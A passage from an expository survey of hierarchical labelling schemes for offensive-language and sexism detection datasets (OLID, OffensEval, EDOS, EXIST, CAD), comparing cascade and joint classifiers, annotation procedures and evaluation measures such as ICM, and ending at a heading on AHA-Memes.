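Under the new labels, 1,713 (37%) of the 4,640 offensive tweets are not abusive. OLID had labelled 1,361 of these as having a target, so most weren't mere swearing. Some of the change comes from caution, because the team chose "not abusive" for any tweet that was impossible to interpret without its context, such as one that greets a friend with a slur. The new labels also depended on judgement. Three annotators reached a kappa of 0.61 on 100 tweets, and 0.86 only after they discussed their disagreements and labelled the same tweets again.

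None of the 9,460 tweets in OLID's negative class was relabelled as abusive, apparently because the team relabelled only the tweets already marked offensive. If crowdworkers had marked a tweet like C "not offensive", this second round would not have found it. There is some evidence of errors in the negative class, as Caselli and colleagues noticed swear words and slurs in it, which the guidelines should have ruled out.

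They also tested whether the new labels were better for detecting hate. They trained one BERT classifier on OLID's offensive tweets and another on the narrower class of abusive tweets, then ran both on HatEval, a collection of tweets about women and immigrants labelled for hate speech. Macro-F1 was 0.528 for the first classifier and 0.591 for the second. The gain came from non-hateful tweets, where the second classifier raised fewer false alarms and recall rose from 0.40 to 0.67. But it also missed more hate, with recall on hateful tweets falling from 0.71 to 0.51 while precision rose only from 0.46 to 0.53.

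### Swear words and the root question

Caselli and colleagues found that about two thirds of the offensive tweets contain a swear word or slur. A detector can therefore do fairly well on the offensive-or-not question with little analysis of meaning. When they flagged every tweet containing a word from a list of 861 strongly offensive terms, they got a macro-F1 of 0.722 on OLID's test set, against 0.828 for the best BERT system of 2019.

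Rosenthal and colleagues found a similar pattern in a newer set of tweets, which they divided into easy and hard ones according to how confident four classifiers were. A list of just 22 curse words reached an F1 of 0.936 on the easy tweets. On the hard ones its macro-F1 was 0.580, slightly above the 0.557 of a BERT model trained on OLID. The comparison is tilted a little against BERT, since its own uncertainty helped define which tweets were hard. Still, post C has no curse word, and a classifier that mostly learned to detect curse words would probably label it harmless.

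### OffensEval 2019 and 2020

OLID became widely known through OffensEval, a competition for offensive language detectors. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) reports that nearly 800 teams signed up for the first edition and 115 submitted results. The organisers turned each question in the tree into a separate task with its own ranking. The best macro-F1 scores were 0.829 for offensive or not, 0.755 for targeted or not, and 0.660 for the kind of target.

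These three numbers don't describe one working detector, because a different team won each task. The later tasks also used filtered data. For the second, teams received only tweets that annotators had labelled offensive, and for the third only those labelled targeted. Kirk and colleagues later used the same approach for sexism. A system could therefore do well at the second task without being able to find offensive tweets. The team that won it, using a set of keyword rules, came 76th in the first task.

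The 2020 edition added Arabic, Danish, Greek and Turkish, but only for the yes-or-no question of whether a tweet was offensive. For English, the organisers kept all three levels and supplied SOLID, a set of nine million tweets labelled by four classifiers trained on OLID. The classifiers labelled about 1.45 million tweets offensive, but only the 188,974 (13%) that all four scored as likely to be offensive went on to the second level. The lower levels therefore lean towards tweets that classifiers easily identify as offensive.

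The extra data helped at the levels where OLID has few examples. Rosenthal and colleagues report that BERT's score rose from 0.687 to 0.729 for type and from 0.589 to 0.643 for target, but fell from 0.816 to 0.809 for the root question. This suggests that some of the difficulty at the lower levels came from a shortage of examples. A tree makes that shortage worse because every "no" removes a tweet from the levels below. OLID's training data has 13,240 tweets for the root question but only 3,876 for the question about targets.

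Other teams have since applied the tree to more languages, including Marathi, and in 2023 its creators called it a "de facto standard" for offensive language.

### How a cascade combines its answers

The competition scores leave open how well a detector handles the whole tree, starting with an unlabelled tweet. In a cascade, the probabilities multiply, because a post can only have a type if the answer at the root is yes:

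P(type) = P(yes at root) × P(type | yes)

The last term is the probability of the type for posts that get a yes. With OLID's three levels, the probability that a tweet targets a group is:

P(group) = P(offensive) × P(targeted | offensive) × P(group | targeted)

For the dataset as a whole, this gives 0.329 × 0.881 × 0.282 = 0.082, which matches the 8.2% in the table of classes. The same formula works for the classifiers' estimates about one post. Suppose they give post C a 0.40 probability of being offensive, 0.95 of being targeted if offensive, and 0.90 of being about a group if targeted. The product is 0.34, or about one in three, so a moderator looking for attacks on groups might well want to see the post.

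Most cascades, however, take the most likely answer at each level instead of keeping the product. For C, the root classifier gives "not offensive" 0.60 and "offensive" 0.40, so the cascade stops and never uses the confident estimates further down. The shortcut can also err towards "offensive". If another post scores 0.55 for offensive, 0.90 for targeted and 0.60 for individual, the cascade returns all three labels, even though their combined probability is only 0.30, lower than the 0.45 for "not offensive".

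The later classifiers cannot correct the first classifier's false alarms or its misses. If the first classifier wrongly flags a harmless post as offensive, the second must label the post targeted or untargeted, because neither the second nor the third has a "not offensive" label.

### Three classifiers or one

An alternative is a joint model, which processes the post once to answer all three questions. Ren, Zhao and Sun compared the two designs on OLID in July 2026, in *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection*. Their cascade uses three separate copies of BERT, one for each question, while their joint model uses a single copy with three small output layers on top. The joint model's training skips questions that don't apply, so a tweet labelled "not offensive", which has no type or target labels, contributes nothing to what the model learns about types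 and targets.

Because some classes are much larger than others, Ren and colleagues tried three ways of training each classifier. Giving more weight to mistakes on rare classes worked best for the first two levels. For the third, they also reduced the weight of examples that were already easy to classify. The differences were small, at most about two points of macro-F1.

The table shows their results on the official test tweets, next to those of the best systems from 2019. As in the competition, each level was a separate test, using tweets already given the correct labels for the levels above.

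| Question | Best in 2019 | Cascade, average of 5 runs | Cascade, single run | Joint model, single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or not | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.794 | 0.780 |
| Targeted or not | 0.755 | 0.716 | 0.709 | 0.638 |
| Kind of target | 0.660 | 0.557 | 0.590 | 0.583 |

The cascade did better on all three questions, by 7.1 points on the second. Ren and colleagues attribute that gap to class imbalance at the second level, where targeted tweets outnumber untargeted ones by more than seven to one. A separate classifier can adapt to this imbalance, while a shared one must handle all three tasks at once. But the cascade has three times as many parameters (328.5 million against 109.5 million) and takes 1.67 times as long per post. The time doesn't triple because most posts stop early, and with OLID's class sizes a post passes through about 1.6 classifiers on average.

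The comparison rests on one run of each design, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Across their five runs of the cascade, scores at the second level had a standard deviation of 3.7 points. If the joint model varies as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, so a 7.1-point gap could easily be partly luck. Large swings are likely because the test set has only 27 untargeted tweets. At the third level, the cascade's single run was 3.3 points above the cascade's average, and the joint model's score of 0.583 also beats that average. The best-supported gap may be the 1.4 points at the root, where the cascade's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points.

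BERT is also an old model. Rosenthal and colleagues got 0.816, 0.705 and 0.568 with it in 2020, so the new cascade is no more accurate overall. The experiment is useful for comparing designs, but it doesn't show whether the same trade-off holds for today's much larger models.

### How many errors start at the root?

Ren and colleagues then ran the cascade from top to bottom, which the competition had never required. They used 1,321 tweets set aside from the training data, and counted a tweet as correct only if every label was right. The accuracy was 0.717, which is modest, since a program that always answers "not offensive" would score about 0.667 on the same measure.

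They attribute 19.6% of all errors to the root classifier and conclude that the later levels cannot correct about a fifth of the mistakes. This is hard to reconcile with their other results. An accuracy of 0.717 means that 28.3% of the tweets, or about 374, were misclassified. If 19.6% of those errors began at the root, the root classifier misjudged 73 tweets, or 5.5% of the total. But its macro-F1 on the same set averaged 0.774 over three runs. With one third of the tweets offensive, and equal numbers of misses and false alarms, that score corresponds to errors on about 20% of tweets. Other mixtures of misses and false alarms give between 17% and 22%, still far above 5.5%.

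The errors at the lower levels suggest the same problem. If only 73 errors began at the root, the other 301 must be among the 440 or so offensive tweets, because a harmless tweet can only be mislabelled at the root. The second and third classifiers would then have mislabelled at least 68% of the offensive tweets. Always answering "targeted, individual" would mislabel only about 45% of them, and two trained classifiers are very unlikely to have done so much worse than a fixed answer.

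One possible explanation is that Ren and colleagues counted only missed offensive tweets as root errors. They stress elsewhere that such tweets never reach the later classifiers. In that case there were 73 misses, and a macro-F1 as low as 0.774 would also require about 210 false alarms. But they found the opposite pattern on the official test set, where most root errors were missed offensive tweets. The balance could differ between the two sets, but probably not by that much.

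Another possibility is that 19.6% is a share of all tweets, not of errors. That would mean 259 root errors, which agrees well with the macro-F1. It would leave 115 errors for the lower levels, which is plausible given how poorly the third classifier did on its own.

| Meaning of the 19.6% | Tweets wrong at the root | Share of all errors | Accuracy if the lower levels were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
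| Share of errors, as stated | 73 | 20% | 94% |
| Share of errors, counting only missed offensive tweets | About 283 | 76% | 79% |
| Share of all tweets | 259 | 69% | 80% |

The last explanation fits best, but the paper doesn't break these errors down by level, so we can't be sure. If the figure is correct as stated, a developer should probably work mainly on the classifiers for type and target. Under either alternative, roughly seven in ten errors or more come from the yes-or-no question at the top, and even perfect classifiers below it would leave about a fifth of tweets mislabelled.

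Ren and colleagues didn't run the joint model from top to bottom, so we also don't know which design gets more tweets entirely right. They avoided the official test set for this part because its labels come in a separate file for each level, and they believed that no public tweets had all three labels. But the files that idontflow hosts include an ID for every test tweet, so the labels can be matched, and Sonntag's *OLID* already lists all 860 test tweets with their three labels in one table. Running both designs on those tweets and counting the errors at each level would answer both questions.

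## EDOS and EXIST: two datasets that draw the line around sexism differently

OLID's annotators could label post D, which repeats a sexist remark to condemn it, in at least three ways. Two later projects begin by asking whether a post is sexist. D is not sexist under the definition in EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism), the dataset that Kirk and colleagues built for a 2023 competition, but it is under the definition in EXIST (sEXism Identification in Social neTworks), a series of competitions that began in 2021.

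### EDOS asks about abuse aimed at women

Kirk and colleagues define sexist content as any abuse, implicit or explicit, directed at women because of their gender. This includes abuse based on gender combined with another characteristic, such as abuse of Muslim women. They chose "sexism" over "misogyny" because misogyny refers to expressions of hate, and they wanted to cover subtler prejudice too.

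An annotator who answers "yes" to the first question picks one of four categories and then one of 11 narrower types, which the team calls vectors.

| Category | Vector | Posts | Share of sexist posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Threats of harm | 80 | 2% |
| Threats | Incitement and encouragement of harm | 363 | 7% |
| Derogation | Descriptive attacks (on abilities, looks, character) | 1,024 | 21% |
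| Derogation | Aggressive and emotive attacks | 961 | 20% |
| Derogation | Dehumanising attacks and sexual objectification | 286 | 6% |
| Animosity | Casual use of gendered slurs and insults | 910 | 19% |
| Animosity | Claims of fixed gender differences, stereotypes | 596 | 12% |
| Animosity | Backhanded compliments | 91 | 2% |
| Animosity | Condescending explanations or advice | 68 | 1% |
| Prejudiced discussion | Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 107 | 2% |
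| Prejudiced discussion | Supporting systemic discrimination | 368 | 8% |
| Total | | 4,854 | 100% |

Post C ("Women should not be allowed to vote") fits the last vector, whereas OLID and *Learning from the Worst* had no obvious place for it. The EDOS team started from earlier classifications of sexism and adjusted them after reading real posts, which may be why EDOS has a place for a call to discriminate.

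The vector "casual use of gendered slurs" doesn't fit the root definition well. It covers posts in which people use words like "bitch" without meaning to attack women, for example to tell someone to stop complaining. Post B calls Mark an idiot and is not sexist, but if it called him a bitch, an annotator following the vector would mark it as sexist. That is hard to describe as abuse directed at women, and nearly a fifth of the sexist posts are in this vector.

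EXIST divides posts by the author's motive. Kirk and colleagues decided against this for EDOS because they thought motive was hard to judge from a single post without context.

### Where the posts came from and who labelled them

Half of the 20,000 posts come from Reddit and half from Gab, a social network that set out to protect free speech, including far-right speech. On Reddit, the team drew on 24 forums used by incels, pick-up artists, men's rights activists and the separatist movement Men Going Their Own Way. It then used six methods to select posts, and found half of them by combining a word such as "she" or "girl" with one of Perspective's scores, such as the one for sexually explicit language. The rest came from searching for sexist words, sampling across the full range of two classifiers' scores, and picking posts on which those classifiers strongly disagreed.

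These methods also shaped the negative class. Many of the posts that annotators labelled not sexist must contain a gendered slur, mention women, or have a high toxicity score. So the EDOS negative class is probably much closer to the boundary than a random sample of harmless posts, and a classifier won't do well by flagging every post about women.

All 19 annotators identified as women and lived in the UK. Kirk and colleagues recruited women to reduce implicit bias and to involve the people whom sexist content harms most. Each annotator had to pass a screening test of 200 posts covering all 11 vectors, and then had to apply detailed guidelines regardless of her personal views (the prescriptive approach).

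If a post's three annotators disagreed on the root question, the label went to a group of two of the paper's authors and two of the most experienced annotators. At the lower levels, these experts stepped in only when no two annotators agreed. A two-to-one vote could therefore settle the category but not the root question, where the experts could side with the lone dissenter. The stricter check at the root makes sense because every later answer depends on it.

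This procedure is careful, but the gold labels still reflect one group's reading of one set of rules. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that people may legitimately disagree about what counts as sexism, and they released each annotator's answers so other researchers can see where the annotators disagreed.

### One in seven "not sexist" posts abuses another group

Abuse aimed mainly at other groups, such as racism or antisemitism, falls outside the EDOS definition of sexism, but the team still asked annotators to flag it. By majority vote, they flagged 2,098 of the 15,146 posts labelled not sexist, or 14%.

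A developer who used the root labels as general hate labels would train a classifier to treat these 2,098 posts as harmless. Of the 6,952 posts in the dataset that abuse some group, 4,854 are sexist and these 2,098, or 30%, are labelled "not sexist". That label is correct, since nobody asked at the root whether a post was racist.

The extra flag is an easy but partial remedy. It leaves 13,048 posts with no further description, and posts A, B and D would all be among them. Other schemes subdivide the negative class much further.

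### Scores at the three levels

As in OffensEval, each level was a separate task, and the last two used only the 970 test posts whose gold label was sexist. The organisers delayed releasing those posts because a post's presence in the set revealed its root label.

| Question | Test posts | Classes | Random guessing | Median team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not | 4,000 | 2 | 0.451 | 0.832 | 0.875 |
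| Category | 970 | 4 | 0.241 | 0.619 | 0.733 |
| Vector | 970 | 11 | 0.063 | 0.423 | 0.561 |

All figures are macro-F1. Kirk and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no detection is substantially easier than the finer tasks, and that high scores on it hide failures to tell kinds of sexism apart. The second point is sound, but the size of the drop in scores is harder to interpret, because random guessing does much better with two classes than with 11. A rough correction is to rescale each score so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect score gets 1, using (score − random) / (1 − random), as an agreement coefficient does. The best scores become 0.77, 0.65 and 0.53, and the drop from yes-or-no detection to the vectors shrinks from 31 points to 24.

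Small classes explain some of what remains. The test set has 14 posts with condescending advice and 205 with descriptive attacks, but macro-F1 gives both vectors equal weight. One extra mistake among the 14 lowers recall for that vector by seven points. Kirk and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of such imbalances from real similarity between vectors. Some confusions do seem to reflect real similarity. For instance, classifiers often mixed up descriptive attacks with stereotypes, which differ mainly in that an attack is openly negative.

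A complete detector would also perform worse than the category and vector scores suggest. If the best root classifier's misses and false alarms were equally common, its macro-F1 of 0.875 would mean about 184 of each. It would miss 19% of the sexist posts, and a cascade would never assign those posts a category. As in OffensEval, a different team won each task.

### The posts that all ten top systems got wrong

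Kirk and colleagues found that the ten best systems for the root question all misjudged the same 162 of the 4,000 test posts. The systems missed 100 sexist posts and labelled 62 others sexist when they were not.

Animosity made up the largest share of the misses, at 41%, and threats the smallest, at 9%. Kirk and colleagues find this unsurprising, because animosity is often implicit while threats are usually explicit. But the categories differ in size, and dividing each category's misses by its number of test posts gives a different result.

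| Category | Sexist test posts | Missed by all ten systems (approx.) | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 89 | 9 | 10% |
| Derogation | 454 | 34 | 7% |
| Animosity | 333 | 41 | 12% |
| Prejudiced discussion | 94 | 16 | 17% |
| Total | 970 | 100 | 10% |

Prejudiced discussion, the category for post C, has the highest rate, while threats do slightly worse than derogation. The numbers are so small that two or three posts either way would change the order of threats and derogation. Still, the result for prejudiced discussion fits what OLID suggested about posts without swear words.

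Two of the paper's authors then read 100 of the 162 posts. They judged that the systems were wrong about 76 and that the gold label was wrong for the other 24, despite trained annotators and expert rulings, though they considered nine of the 24 arguable. The share of wrong labels in the whole dataset is probably much lower, since ten good systems all disagreed with the label on these posts. Annotators had trouble distinguishing attacks on one woman from statements about women in general. "This woman is just stupid", for example, should be "not sexist" because nothing in it refers to her gender.

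Of the 76 real errors, 52 were cases of missed sexism, including jokes, irony and belittling compliments. The other 24 were false alarms, including criticisms of one woman's behaviour, neutral descriptions of anti-feminist groups, and counter-speech, such as a complaint that women have to entertain men to avoid being attacked.

Kirk and colleagues found the counter-speech by reading the posts. The labels don't mark it, so the researchers can't say what share of it the systems flagged by mistake.

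### EXIST also admits posts that report or condemn sexism

EXIST's root question is much broader. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz et al., 2025) describes a task in which a classifier must decide whether a tweet expresses sexist ideas, either because it is sexist itself or because "it describes a sexist situation, or it criticizes a sexist behavior". Post D both describes a sexist situation and criticizes sexist behavior, so the answer is "yes".

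For tweets with a "yes", the next level asks about the author's intention:

- **Direct:** the message is sexist or incites sexism.
- **Reported:** the author shares a sexist situation that a woman has suffered, whether it happened to the author or to someone else. One example is a tweet by a passenger who wakes on the subway to find a man's hand on her leg.
- **Judgemental:** the author condemns sexist situations or behaviour. The example is a tweet remarking that, "as usual", it was the woman who gave up her job for the family.

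The organisers added this level in 2023. For memes and videos, they use only "direct" and "judgemental". In a further question, annotators choose one or more of five categories: ideology and inequality, stereotyping and dominance, objectification, sexual violence, and misogyny with non-sexual violence.

The table shows the four test posts in both trees.

| Post | EDOS | EXIST, version for tweets |
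|---|---|---|
| A (train) | Not sexist | Not sexist |
| B (Mark) | Not sexist | Not sexist |
| C (vote) | Sexist, prejudiced discussion, supporting systemic discrimination | Sexist, direct, stereotyping and dominance |
| D (sister) | Not sexist | Sexist, reported or judgemental, stereotyping and dominance |

D's intention is debatable. It reports something that happened to the author's sister, which suggests "reported", but "Disgraceful" is a condemnation. Its category is the same as C's, because the category describes the sexism that a post contains and not who holds the view. (An annotator could also give C the label for ideology and inequality.)

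According to EXIST's 2026 website, the question about intention gives insight into how social networks help produce and spread sexist messages. A broad opening question suits that purpose. A sociologist who wants to know how often women describe harassment online could look up the "reported" tweets in EXIST, but in EDOS they would have to search the 15,146 posts labelled not sexist.

The narrower EDOS root is safer for moderation, because a filter trained on EXIST's root labels alone would learn to remove D along with C. Developers could avoid this by keeping only the "direct" posts as positives and moving the others to the negative class, which brings the labels fairly close to those of EDOS. Converting EDOS labels to match EXIST's requires rereading the posts.

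Pooling the two datasets is also risky, because both appear to answer the question "sexist or not?" but define sexism differently. NetGuardAI, a team in the 2025 competition, experimented with EDOS as extra training data for EXIST but left it out of the final system. Plaza and colleagues don't give the team's reason. Differences in platform and language could matter as much as the definition, but a classifier trained on both datasets would be given tweets like D labelled as sexist and similar Reddit comments labelled as not sexist.

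### Competitors who misread the labels

Labelling a protest against sexism "sexist" goes against ordinary usage, and some participants seem to have replaced the official definitions with more intuitive ones. In *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026) write that a meme gets a "yes" if it depicts a sexist situation or endorses sexist behaviour, whereas the organisers write "criticizes" instead of "endorses". Their definition of "judgemental" a few lines later is correct. *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (2026) describes "judgemental" as implicit or ironic sexist intent. Under that description, a meme that mocks women ironically would be judgemental, though its author condemns nothing. The official definition would make it direct.

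The official wording may have contributed to the misreading. The EXIST 2026 website defines the root question for memes as whether a meme describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour, and omits memes that are sexist themselves. A stray closing bracket suggests that part of the sentence is missing. A classifier learns from the labels, not the description, so a misreading needn't lower a team's score. It matters more when someone is writing instructions for a language model or interpreting why annotators disagreed.

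### Keeping the disagreement at the root

Since 2023, EXIST has used an approach called learning with disagreement, which treats differences between annotators as information about a subjective question rather than noise. It keeps a split vote as a soft label, whereas EDOS sends split votes to experts.

Six people annotated each tweet. Suppose that two of them call post D "not sexist", two call it "reported" and two call it "judgemental". The soft label for the root question is then 0.67 for "sexist" and 0.33 for "not sexist", and the soft label for intention is one third for each of the three answers.

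EXIST also derives ordinary gold labels, which it calls hard labels. At the root, a class needs more than three of the six votes, so D is "sexist". For intention, a class needs more than two votes, and none of D's classes has that many. The organisers remove posts without a winning class from the hard test, so D would be left out of the hard test of intention but kept in the soft one. A tweet that splits three to three at the root is also left out of the hard test there. Removing these posts probably makes the hard tests easier.

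Soft labels also keep a minority's answers to the questions that follow the initial yes-or-no. If only two of six annotators call a post sexist and both choose "direct", the gold label is "not sexist", but "direct" gets a third of the weight in the soft label. Soft labels still don't separate post A from post B, since all six annotators would presumably answer "no" to both.

EXIST added TikTok videos in 2025, and trained students labelled them in pairs of one man and one woman. With two annotators, a soft label can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, which shows disagreement in much less detail than six votes would. A video gets a hard label only if both annotators agree.

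### How ICM scores a hierarchy

EXIST ranks systems with the Information Contrast Measure (ICM), adapted from Amigó and Delgado's *Evaluating Extreme Hierarchical Multi-label Classification* (2022). The organisers object to macro-F1 because it treats all mistakes alike. They want the score to penalise confusing "not sexist" with a kind of sexism more heavily than confusing two kinds of sexism.

ICM starts from the information content (IC) of a label, which is −log₂ of the share of posts that have it. Rare labels therefore have a higher IC. If two labels share a parent in the tree, their combined IC is the sum of both minus the IC of the parent, so that the shared part doesn't count twice. The score for one post is:

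ICM = 2 × IC(answer) + 2 × IC(gold) − 3 × IC(answer and gold combined)

In an invented dataset, half of the tweets are not sexist, a quarter are direct, an eighth are reported and an eighth are judgemental. The IC is 1 for "not sexist", 2 for "direct", and 3 for both "reported" and "judgemental". The parent label "sexist" covers half of the tweets, so its IC is also 1. If the gold label for D is "judgemental", the possible answers score as follows.

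| Classifier's answer | IC of the answer | Combined IC | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgemental | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Direct | 2 | 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 | −2 |
| Reported | 3 | 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 | −3 |
| Not sexist | 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | −4 |

"Not sexist" gets the lowest score, as the organisers intended, because the only parent it shares with "judgemental" is the top of the tree, which covers all tweets and has an information content (IC) of 0. "Reported" scores below "direct" only because it is rarer, and rarer labels carry a larger penalty when they are wrong.

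Whether this order is right depends on how the labels are used. A researcher measuring how much people discuss sexism would rather have D in the wrong subclass than lose it. A moderator would prefer the reverse, since labelling D "direct" could lead a platform to delete a protest against sexism, while "not sexist" would leave it online. ICM depends on the tree, and EXIST's tree puts D closer to C than to a harmless post, whereas in the EDOS tree, calling D sexist would be a mistake at the root.

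To compare tasks, the organisers convert the average score to a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what a system would get by assigning no labels. Anything lower also counts as 0. The conversion is 0.5 + ICM / (2 × the perfect score), so 0.5 means an ICM of zero, not that half of the answers were right.

### The soft version of ICM

For soft labels, Plaza and colleagues define the information content (IC) of a label as −log₂ of the probability that a post reaches at least that label's level of agreement, so rarer levels of agreement have higher IC. They estimate this probability from a normal distribution. When the answer and the gold label give a class different shares, the combined IC uses the larger share.

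Suppose the share of annotators who answer "sexist" averages one half across a dataset, with a standard deviation of one third, and that five of six annotators call D sexist. The gold label's IC is 2.91, the sum of 2.66 for "sexist" at 5/6 and 0.25 for "not sexist" at 1/6. If a classifier predicts an even split, the prediction's IC is 1 + 1 = 2, and the combined IC is 2.66 + 1 = 3.66. The ICM is then 2 × 2 + 2 × 2.91 − 3 × 3.66 = −1.16.

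| Predicted share answering "sexist" | Soft ICM |
|---|---|
| 5/6 (correct) | 2.91 |
| 6/6 | 1.36 |
| 4/6 | 0.70 |
| 3/6 | −1.16 |

A classifier that gives D a 100% probability of being sexist loses more than half of the possible score, even though its answer matches the majority's. Predictions for a soft test must match how divided people are, so scores tend to be lower than on a hard test.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

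The 2026 edition of EXIST covered memes and videos in English and Spanish, and received 1,306 sets of predictions from 122 teams. Fasulo and colleagues came first in the soft ranking for meme categories, and their scores fell from one level to the next.

| Question about memes | Soft score (rank) | Hard score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not | 0.537 (4th) | 0.636 (14th) |
| Intention | 0.429 (4th) | 0.501 (12th) |
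| Categories | 0.347 (1st) | 0.418 (8th) |

These are normalised ICM scores. The winning score for categories is below 0.5, so the ICM itself was negative. A system has to match the votes for five overlapping categories as well as the root, and each share of votes it gets wrong lowers the score. On the EXIST (2026) leaderboard for the root question on videos, the best soft score among 58 entries is 0.594, compared with 0.274 for a program that always answers "not sexist".

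The competition last included tweets in 2025, and scores on them were higher. The best scores on the yes-or-no question were 0.670 in the soft evaluation and 0.841 in the hard one. For intention, they were 0.465 and 0.662. Plaza and colleagues attribute the lower soft scores for intention to that question probably being more ambiguous.

The F1 scores from 2025 are easier to compare with those of EDOS. Mario, the system that won both hard rankings for tweets, had an F1 of 0.817 for the sexist class at the root and a macro-F1 of 0.569 for intention. The EDOS figure for the second level is much higher, at 0.733, but EXIST includes the harmless tweets when it scores intention, so a mistake at the root also lowers the score at the next level. This is a more realistic test of a complete detector. The leaderboards give only overall scores, so they don't show how often systems mistook a post like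 D for one like C.

Fasulo and colleagues' system uses the multiplication that most cascades skip. One shared network estimates the probability that a meme is sexist and, separately, the probability that a sexist meme is judgemental. If these are 0.7 and 0.8 for a meme version of post D, the final distribution is:

- Judgemental: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
- Direct: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
- Not sexist: 0.30

Uncertainty in the first yes-or-no answer carries through to the later answers, which the soft evaluation rewards. For the hard evaluation, the system stops if the first probability is below 0.5, as an ordinary cascade does. The team didn't tune this threshold, which may partly explain the system's lower ranks in that evaluation.

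The team also tried building the hierarchy into the network by scaling down the information that reaches the lower levels when a meme is probably not sexist. This made little difference. They submitted the basic design twice with different random starting points, and it scored 0.429 and 0.399 for intention, while the modified design scored 0.419. Since two copies of the same system differed by three points, small differences in rank are weak evidence that one design is better than another.

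In 2026 the organisers supplied a new kind of evidence about disagreement: recordings of people's brain activity, heart rate and eye movements as they looked at the memes and videos. They hoped to capture reactions that annotators' conscious answers leave out. Fasulo and colleagues tested the brain recordings across 15,477 viewings and found no measurable difference between sexist and other memes. For intention, the difference was statistically detectable but negligible. Their own system didn't use the recordings. These may still be useful, since the team looked only for simple linear patterns and didn't test the other signals.

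## CAD and AHA-Memes: labelling the posts that are not hateful

EDOS doesn't label counter-speech, but two other datasets do label kinds of harmless posts. *Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) presents the Contextual Abuse Dataset, about 25,000 Reddit posts and comments with separate categories for counter-speech and for non-hateful slurs. AHA-Memes, a set of Arabic memes collected by Kmainasi and colleagues, still starts with a yes-or-no question but then sorts both the hateful and the harmless memes into categories.

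### Six categories for Reddit conversations

CAD's annotators gave each entry one or more of six categories:

- Identity-directed abuse: a negative statement about a social category such as religion, race, gender or class.
- Affiliation-directed abuse: the same for groups that people join more or less voluntarily, such as parties and professions.
- Person-directed abuse: an attack on an identifiable person, either in the conversation or outside it.
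- Counter-speech: a reply that challenges or condemns someone else's abuse.
- Non-hateful slurs: a slur that the author has reclaimed, for example, or mentions in order to comment on prejudice.
- Neutral: everything else.

The paper's diagram puts the first three categories under "abusive" and the other three under "non-abusive", like a tree with a yes-or-no root, but an entry can have categories from both halves. A reply that condemns a racist comment and calls its author an idiot is both counter-speech and person-directed abuse. If the scheme began with a yes-or-no question, the annotator would have to pick one branch. Among the training entries that aren't neutral, 10.5% have more than one category.

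CAD's affiliation category is also useful because people disagree about who can be a target of hate. "Greens are vermin" would be affiliation-directed abuse in CAD, and a researcher can count that category as hate or leave it out.

Of the four test posts, A (the late train) is neutral. The paper gives a nearly identical complaint, about "a right bloody day", as an example of a neutral entry. B (the insult to Mark) is person-directed abuse, with a second label for whether Mark is part of the conversation. C (the call to deny women the vote) is identity-directed abuse, though its type is debatable. CAD's definition of threatening language covers support for harming a group and counts social exclusion as harm, so C might qualify. An annotator who finds that too strong could choose animosity, the type for implicit abuse.

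D is hard to place, even though CAD has a counter-speech category. Vidgen and colleagues treat counter-speech as a response to abuse earlier in the thread, whereas D condemns a remark that somebody made to its author's sister, apparently offline. D is counter-speech if it is a reply to a sexist comment, but if it opens a conversation it is probably neutral, in which case CAD doesn't distinguish it from A.

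### What annotators learned from the thread

Many hate speech datasets show annotators one post at a time. CAD's annotators worked through whole Reddit conversations and recorded whether each label rested on the entry alone or also on earlier comments. "Go do it!" is harmless on its own, but not as a reply to someone who wants to shoot members of a group. Context can also change who a post appears to target. On these forums, "orange man bad" looks like an insult to Donald Trump, but people usually write it to mock his left-wing opponents.

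| Category | Labels | Share of all labels | Needed earlier comments | Fleiss' kappa | BERT's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-directed abuse | 2,712 | 9.9% | 25% | 0.419 or 0.498 | 0.455 |
| Affiliation-directed abuse | 1,366 | 5.0% | 24% | 0.453 | 0.416 |
| Person-directed abuse | 1,112 | 4.0% | 31% | 0.513 | 0.411 |
| Counter-speech | 220 | 0.8% | 100% | 0.267 | 0.091 |
| Non-hateful slurs | 149 | 0.5% | 0% | 0.754 | Not tested |
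| Neutral | 21,935 | 79.8% | Not recorded | 0.579 | 0.902 |

(The paper gives two different kappas for identity-directed abuse.)

About a quarter of the abusive labels, 1,346 of 5,190, depended on earlier comments. Annotators who saw each entry on its own would presumably have labelled many of these entries neutral. The negative classes of other datasets may therefore contain some abuse that is recognisable only in its original conversation.

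The new categories, counter-speech and non-hateful slurs, together make up less than 2% of the non-abusive labels, and the rest are still "neutral". One reason is that the team chose 16 Reddit forums that were likely to contain abuse, sampled conversations from them, and labelled every comment, instead of searching for keywords. Sampling this way gives a more realistic mixture, but few examples of anything rare.

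### Annotators agreed about slurs but not about counter-speech

Two trained annotators labelled each entry independently, and an expert then led a discussion of every disagreement. The kappa for counter-speech is 0.267. When a class is this rare, kappa is close to the chance that one annotator chooses the label when the other has, provided both use it about equally often. So when one annotator chose counter-speech, the other agreed only about a quarter of the time.

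Vidgen and colleagues attribute this partly to rarity, since annotators had little practice with the category. But non-hateful slurs are even rarer and have the highest kappa, 0.754. Their other explanations seem more important. It is often unclear whether a reply opposes abuse or quietly supports it, and an annotator who misses the original abuse will also miss the replies that challenge it. Annotators can see a slur in the entry itself.

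The BERT classifier found only about 9% of counter-speech. This is little evidence of whether a classifier could learn the category, because BERT received each entry without the rest of the thread, and every counter-speech label depended on the thread. BERT had the same problem with identity-directed abuse, where it found 60% of the entries that annotators could judge alone and 25% of those that needed context. The team merged non-hateful slurs into the neutral class for the classifier tests because there were so few, so the tests don't show whether BERT could have learned to recognise them.

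### AHA-Memes sorts harmless memes by tone

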